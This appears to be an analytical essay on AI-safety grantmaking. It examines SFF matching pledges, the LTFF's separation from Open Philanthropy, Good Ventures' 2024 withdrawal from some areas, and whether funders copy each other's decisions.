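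The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) explains in *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* that an applicant who opts in chooses a matching rate, the amount of outside donations it hopes to raise, and a baseline that it wants as an ordinary grant. Suppose an applicant asks for a $35,000 baseline and a two-to-one match on $50,000 of donations, so the largest possible match is $100,000. If the round's total recommendation is $100,000, the first $35,000 is an ordinary grant and the remaining $65,000 depends on donations. If the recommendation is $250,000, SFF pledges the full $100,000 match and gives the other $150,000 as an ordinary grant.

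SFF's software also gives more weight to applicants who ask for a match. It multiplies the recommenders' valuations by the combined value of SFF's money and the donations it should attract, divided by the value of SFF's money alone. Suppose the value of each extra dollar to an applicant falls linearly to zero at $200,000. The first $100,000 is then worth three times as much as the second. If SFF pledges $100,000 as a one-to-one match and expects donors to give the other $100,000, the ratio is 4 to 3, so the applicant gets a third more weight. A lower matching rate raises the weight further, but the applicant has to raise more from donors to collect the pledge.

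SFF's matching pledges give donors a good reason to support a project that SFF also likes, but they are riskier for the applicant than ordinary grants. Modeling Cooperation, which builds research tools for AI governance, told donors that SFF would match up to $26,000 one to one, but only if it raised at least $10,000. A project with few contacts could persuade SFF's recommenders and still raise too little to get the match. SFF says that one purpose of the programme is to defer to other donors, to some extent, on how much a project should receive. Matching therefore removes the penalty for having another funder by letting other donors' judgements decide part of SFF's grant, which is a limited and open form of copying.

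The match also doesn't prove that a donation was additional. SFF accepts donations that people promised before the pledge, or made without knowing about it, as long as the money arrives after SFF announces the pledge and before the deadline. It excludes money that comes directly or indirectly from the round's own funders. Moskovitz became one of them in 2026, so if SFF applies that rule strictly, a Coefficient Giving grant funded by Good Ventures would not unlock a 2026 pledge.

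## Shared staff, money and advice, and what happened when the largest donor withdrew

Two funders can agree on an applicant without either knowing what the other decided. If one person evaluates applications for both, that person's mistakes affect both decisions. A fund that depends on a larger funder for its budget has a reason to avoid grants the larger one would dislike. Two donors who take their ideas from the same adviser will both miss whatever the adviser leaves out.

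### The LTFF's separation from Open Philanthropy

Until 2023 the LTFF shared people, money and advice with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds described these ties in August of that year, when it announced plans to loosen them. Asya Bergal became the LTFF's chair in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later. The chair of a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, also worked there. Claire Zabel supervised both of them at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds, and regularly advised the head of EA Funds on strategy and day-to-day problems. In the year before the announcement, Open Philanthropy also provided a substantial part of both funds' budgets and covered all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year.

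Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the separation after FTX's collapse removed another large funder. Both sides hoped for a wider range of views among funders and fewer projects that relied on a single funder. They also wanted people to feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and the LTFF to feel free to support work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. Both chairs stepped down and Zabel gave up her advisory role. But the new rule covered only chairs, so an Open Philanthropy employee could still serve as an ordinary fund manager.

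Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with a match. For six months it would give $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund. Zabel wrote that the aim was to amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy, and that nobody should read the match as a strong endorsement. The match excluded the largest existing donors, because matching them might make the funds dependent on those donors instead. Other donors' gifts therefore determined how much Open Philanthropy gave, whereas the usual worry is that other donors follow Open Philanthropy. But Open Philanthropy still supplied two thirds of the money raised through the match, on condition that the funds kept operating broadly as before.

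The LTFF used up its match by 21 December 2023, more than a month early. Other donors had given it $1.75 million, compared with the $720,000 that EA Funds had expected over the full six months. With the match, the LTFF had raised most of the $6 million that EA Funds thought it could usefully spend in those six months. Donors gave less to the Infrastructure Fund, which had drawn only $1.3 million of its match.

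The LTFF made about $10 million in grants in 2022, but a later appeal put its needs at "likely well over $1M annually", and it had about $3.7 million left when it closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* cites two reasons for the closure: the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and newer funders had moved into the LTFF's area. It does not give Open Philanthropy as a reason. Although the LTFF had loosened its ties to Open Philanthropy, the head of the fund also wrote that he had begun to let the legal and reputational worries of its host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, shape what he would consider.

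The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new full-time team, with the LTFF's former head as an adviser. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* gives the new fund's starting budget as about $1 million, so it can replace few of the grants that a larger funder declines, even if its judgement is fully independent. Nobody has published a comparison of the LTFF's decisions before and after 2023, so the effect of the separation on its choices is unknown.

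### Open Philanthropy's advice to other donors

Luke Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy, where he worked, regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks. In the past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. If an applicant was strong but unsuitable for Good Ventures, staff would recommend it to another donor. He stressed that these donors were independent and declined most of the recommendations, but said that together the recommendations often got a group funded.

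The donors choose independently from a list that Open Philanthropy has drawn up. If its staff send a project to five donors who decide independently and each decline 70% of what they see, there is an 83% chance that at least one will fund it. A project that the staff rejected would reach none of the donors this way, although they might hear of it elsewhere.

Oliver Habryka replied that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. He also thought that most grants that staff liked but Good Ventures would not make never found another funder, but he was less sure of this and wrote that it would not surprise him much if 60% found one. He suspected that staff were worse at judging projects on which Good Ventures had strong views about reputation, because they needed to stay on good terms with it.

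Muehlhauser answered that the 95% figure was wrong, including for his own AI governance team. He also disputed Habryka's main example, policy work with the political right, some of which Good Ventures preferred not to fund. He wrote that his team had consistently helped such projects find money, and that the shortage was of promising projects. Habryka did not believe this and thought Open Philanthropy rarely met the people who could do such work. But he accepted that Good Ventures' share might be much lower in AI governance. He offered to bet that its share for Open Philanthropy as a whole was above 90% in 2024, after discounting gifts that other donors would have made anyway.

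Coefficient Giving later reported that it had directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024, and Habryka put Good Ventures' grants at about $600 million a year. Those figures put Good Ventures' share of the total at roughly 86%. The share rises to 92% if Open Philanthropy deserves credit for only half of the other donors' money, as Habryka suggested for one large project. His 95% figure was therefore probably too high, but he might still have won his bet. These totals cover all causes, and neither man gave a figure for AI safety alone.

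### New donors, old advisers

Funding from other donors has grown since that exchange. Coefficient Giving now runs multi-donor funds and has hired Joe Huston to expand its advisory work for major philanthropists. Donors who join these funds make grantees less dependent on Good Ventures' money, but Coefficient Giving's staff still choose the grants.

Habryka had doubted in 2024 that this arrangement could give a new donor independent advice. He argued that anyone bringing more than about $200 million should set up a separate organisation, perhaps with some of Open Philanthropy's staff, because staff who stayed would keep Dustin Moskovitz's reputation in mind. Moskovitz replied that he would like to be one important donor among several and would be happy to leave the board.

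The largest new source of money is the AI companies themselves. Stan estimated the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year, depending on two stock market listings. One of them, Anthropic's, took place in November 2026. In a conversation with Habryka earlier that year, Austin Chen of Manifund said that Anthropic employees who could already sell shares seemed to be planning to give mostly through Longview Philanthropy. If so, many new donors would add only one new evaluator. Habryka, who was about to launch a rival service, guessed that advisers would never show these donors many of the grants they thought the donors would find weird, and would avoid some grants for fear of angering another funder.

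That service, Lightcone Commons, lets each funder choose which evaluators to follow, or bring its own. Before the first round, it published a tentative list of funders. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if others put in the same amount, and Moskovitz about $5 million. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to give about $2 million each, and two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them. Tallinn and Moskovitz would supply about 60% of the money. The list had eight sources of money, but their opinions were probably not all independent. Habryka runs the platform and was an LTFF fund manager, and some of his LTFF colleagues planned to continue at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

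Funders can also run short of money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI, and AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation certainly are. He asks how likely the leading companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. After such a fall, every funder might reject an applicant in the same month, and an outsider could easily think the funders were copying each other.

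### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would leave a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default would not enter new ones. It did not publish a full list, but one area it named was research on whether AI systems could have moral status. Good Ventures also held back from some right-of-centre AI policy work and from parts of the rationalist community, a movement centred on the website LessWrong.

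Moskovitz explained the decision in the comments. He wrote that controversial grants used up his energy, attention and political influence, and that he had less of those than of money. He said of the areas he was leaving, "I generally believe they are all valuable", though he found some less convincing than others. He hoped other people would fund them.

Moskovitz's withdrawal is an unusual test of whether funders follow each other, because his judgement was mostly favourable and funders who copied it had little reason to leave too. If other funders had left anyway, that would have been strong evidence of following. If they stepped in, that is weak evidence of how they respond to another funder's ordinary rejections, which come without a public explanation.

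Some funders did step in. The research organisation Rethink Priorities had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. A staff member reported that the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, had promised to sustain the insect work through 2026. Its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement money for research on the possible sentience of AI systems, but had no long-term commitments.

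The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) totals do not show a clear response to the withdrawal. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* put its 2024 main round at $19.86 million, above an estimate of $5 million to $15 million. Benjamin Todd, who evaluated applications in that round, attributed the extra money to the good opportunities that Good Ventures had left behind. But SFF often exceeds its estimates, and it gave more than twice its estimate in early 2023, before the withdrawal. Its rounds distributed about $42 million in 2023, $24 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, so SFF gave less in the year of the withdrawal than in the year before. It may still have moved money towards the abandoned areas, but that would not show up in the totals.

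Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for the lack of alternatives. He wrote that it had declined to pay for developing and running SFF and Lightspeed Grants, and that its staff had discouraged him from working on them. Another commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay those costs, and doubted that a programme that depended on Open Philanthropy's money would add much diversity. Habryka answered that he had built Lightspeed to bring in other funders. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear about the discouragement and that he also wanted more funders in these areas.

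In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed course. It agreed to consider work on AI moral status again, and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and futurism work case by case.

### How a shortage of money raises the bar

Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures. He guessed that groups it would not support could reach only about 25% of the available money. In SFF's 2024 round, a dollar given to one of these groups had to do 1.5 to 3 times more good to win funding.

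This can happen even if funders don't copy each other. Suppose the first dollar for the excluded projects does 10 units of good, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $40 million. With $24 million to spend, funders stop when the next dollar would do 4 units of good. If only $6 million of that is available to these projects, funders stop at 8.5 units. The minimum good a dollar must do to be granted has more than doubled, although the remaining funders rate every project as highly as before.

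If SFF's recommenders were copying other funders, they would value the excluded groups less, and extra money would do little to help those groups. If they were short of money, they would still value the groups and would fund more of them if they could. Todd's account fits a shortage better, since he urged donors to look for gaps in these areas. One reader replied that the post had convinced them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares so they could donate sooner.

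His figures are rough personal estimates. Zvi Mowshowitz described the 2024 round similarly, but his account adds less support than it seems to, because the two men were describing the same pool of applicants and had probably discussed it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists both as recommenders.

### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue called Lighthaven, is the clearest case of a group that kept other support after Open Philanthropy refused it money. *The Big Nonprofits Post* reported in 2024 that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund Lightcone even though its own recommenders thought it highly effective. FTX had also sued Lightcone, which made fundraising very hard until they settled, and the settlement was expensive.

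Mowshowitz made Lightcone his top pick across all categories in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. He disclosed that he had long-standing relationships with the people there and sat on the board of its former parent organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone in 2025, but his support does not explain the grant. The main track contributed $1,245,000, while the freedom track, where Mowshowitz was a recommender, contributed only $26,000. Lightcone needed roughly $3 million a year, so the grant covered less than half of its needs, and $500,000 of SFF's money depended on matching donations.

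SFF's main-track recommenders clearly did not treat Open Philanthropy's refusal as decisive, and they had good reason not to. Word had spread that the refusal did not reflect the Open Philanthropy staff's view of Lightcone's work. SFF also knew Lightcone far better than it knows most applicants, because Habryka had helped build SFF's evaluation system. An unknown group that Open Philanthropy declined without explanation could not count on the same treatment.

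By 2026 Moskovitz was planning to give through Lightcone's own platform. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote about Lightcone Commons and a few top picks instead of updating his list of nonprofits.

### Two SFF practices

SFF's one-enthusiast rule protects unusual projects better when its recommenders think independently. If each of twelve recommenders independently has a 20% chance of loving a project, there is a 93% chance that at least one will and a 0.4% chance that a majority will. If all twelve rely on the same opinion, the chance that at least one will love it falls to 20%.

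The 2025 results suggest that recommenders differed. In 30 of the 88 recommendations that SFF listed, all the money came from one of the three tracks. Some of these cases may reflect funging rather than disagreement, and Habryka warned that people may rank a project low because they expect others to pay.

Recommenders also work within rules set by SFF's managers. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 SFF blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organisations, which affected about 25 groups and delayed between $3 million and $10 million. On his account, one central decision overrode many separate ones. He gave this as a main reason for starting a competitor.

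The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) list of further funding opportunities has a more mixed effect. For the 2025 list, SFF reran its software once with an extra $5 million and once with an extra $15 million, and published who would have received the money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received another $220,000 in the first case and $1,210,000 in the second. Donors can see from this that SFF's recommenders wanted to give METR more and ran out of money, which an ordinary grant announcement leaves out.

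A donor who gives to METR because of the list adds money but no new judgement. Donors who follow the list separately could also give a project too much. If ten of them each gave METR $200,000, it would receive $2 million, far more than the software allocated to it even with $15 million to spend. SFF asks people to report large donations, which might help it spot this. The list is also less reliable than the main results. Todd said of the 2024 version that recommenders had put less effort into thinking about grants at this margin. The list works best as a set of projects to investigate, especially for a donor who knows something that the recommenders did not.

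### What public grant records can test

Public records can show which groups two funders both supported, how much each gave, and often which gave first. They could also show whether groups that lost Good Ventures' money received more from SFF afterwards. They can't show how a funder responds when another funder turns down an applicant, because they leave out the applicants who got nothing.

Overlap between two funders' grants is, by itself, weak evidence of copying. Suppose the two funders in the earlier worked example, one right 80% of the time and the other 70%, judged its 100 projects independently. Each would make 50 grants, and 31 projects would get money from both. If they chose at random, the overlap would be about 25. The extra six arise because both funders often recognise the same good projects, but a researcher who saw only the grants could easily mistake them for copying.

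Grant records are also incomplete. The Transformative AI Fund will leave private grants out of its public database and include them only in totals. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that reports on its private funds go directly to donors, partly so the funds can support confidential projects. So a group that seems to have lost its funding may have found a private donor, and two funders who seem to disagree may have agreed in private.

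A proper test of anchoring would need a list of everyone who applied to two funders, with the date and result of each application. It would also need the second funder's opinion of each applicant, formed before it heard about the first funder's decision. Lightcone Commons is better placed than most to collect this data because it took over applications from the LTFF and records how each evaluator ranks the applicants. It could ask new applicants where else they have been turned down, and show evaluators the answers only after they submit a first ranking.
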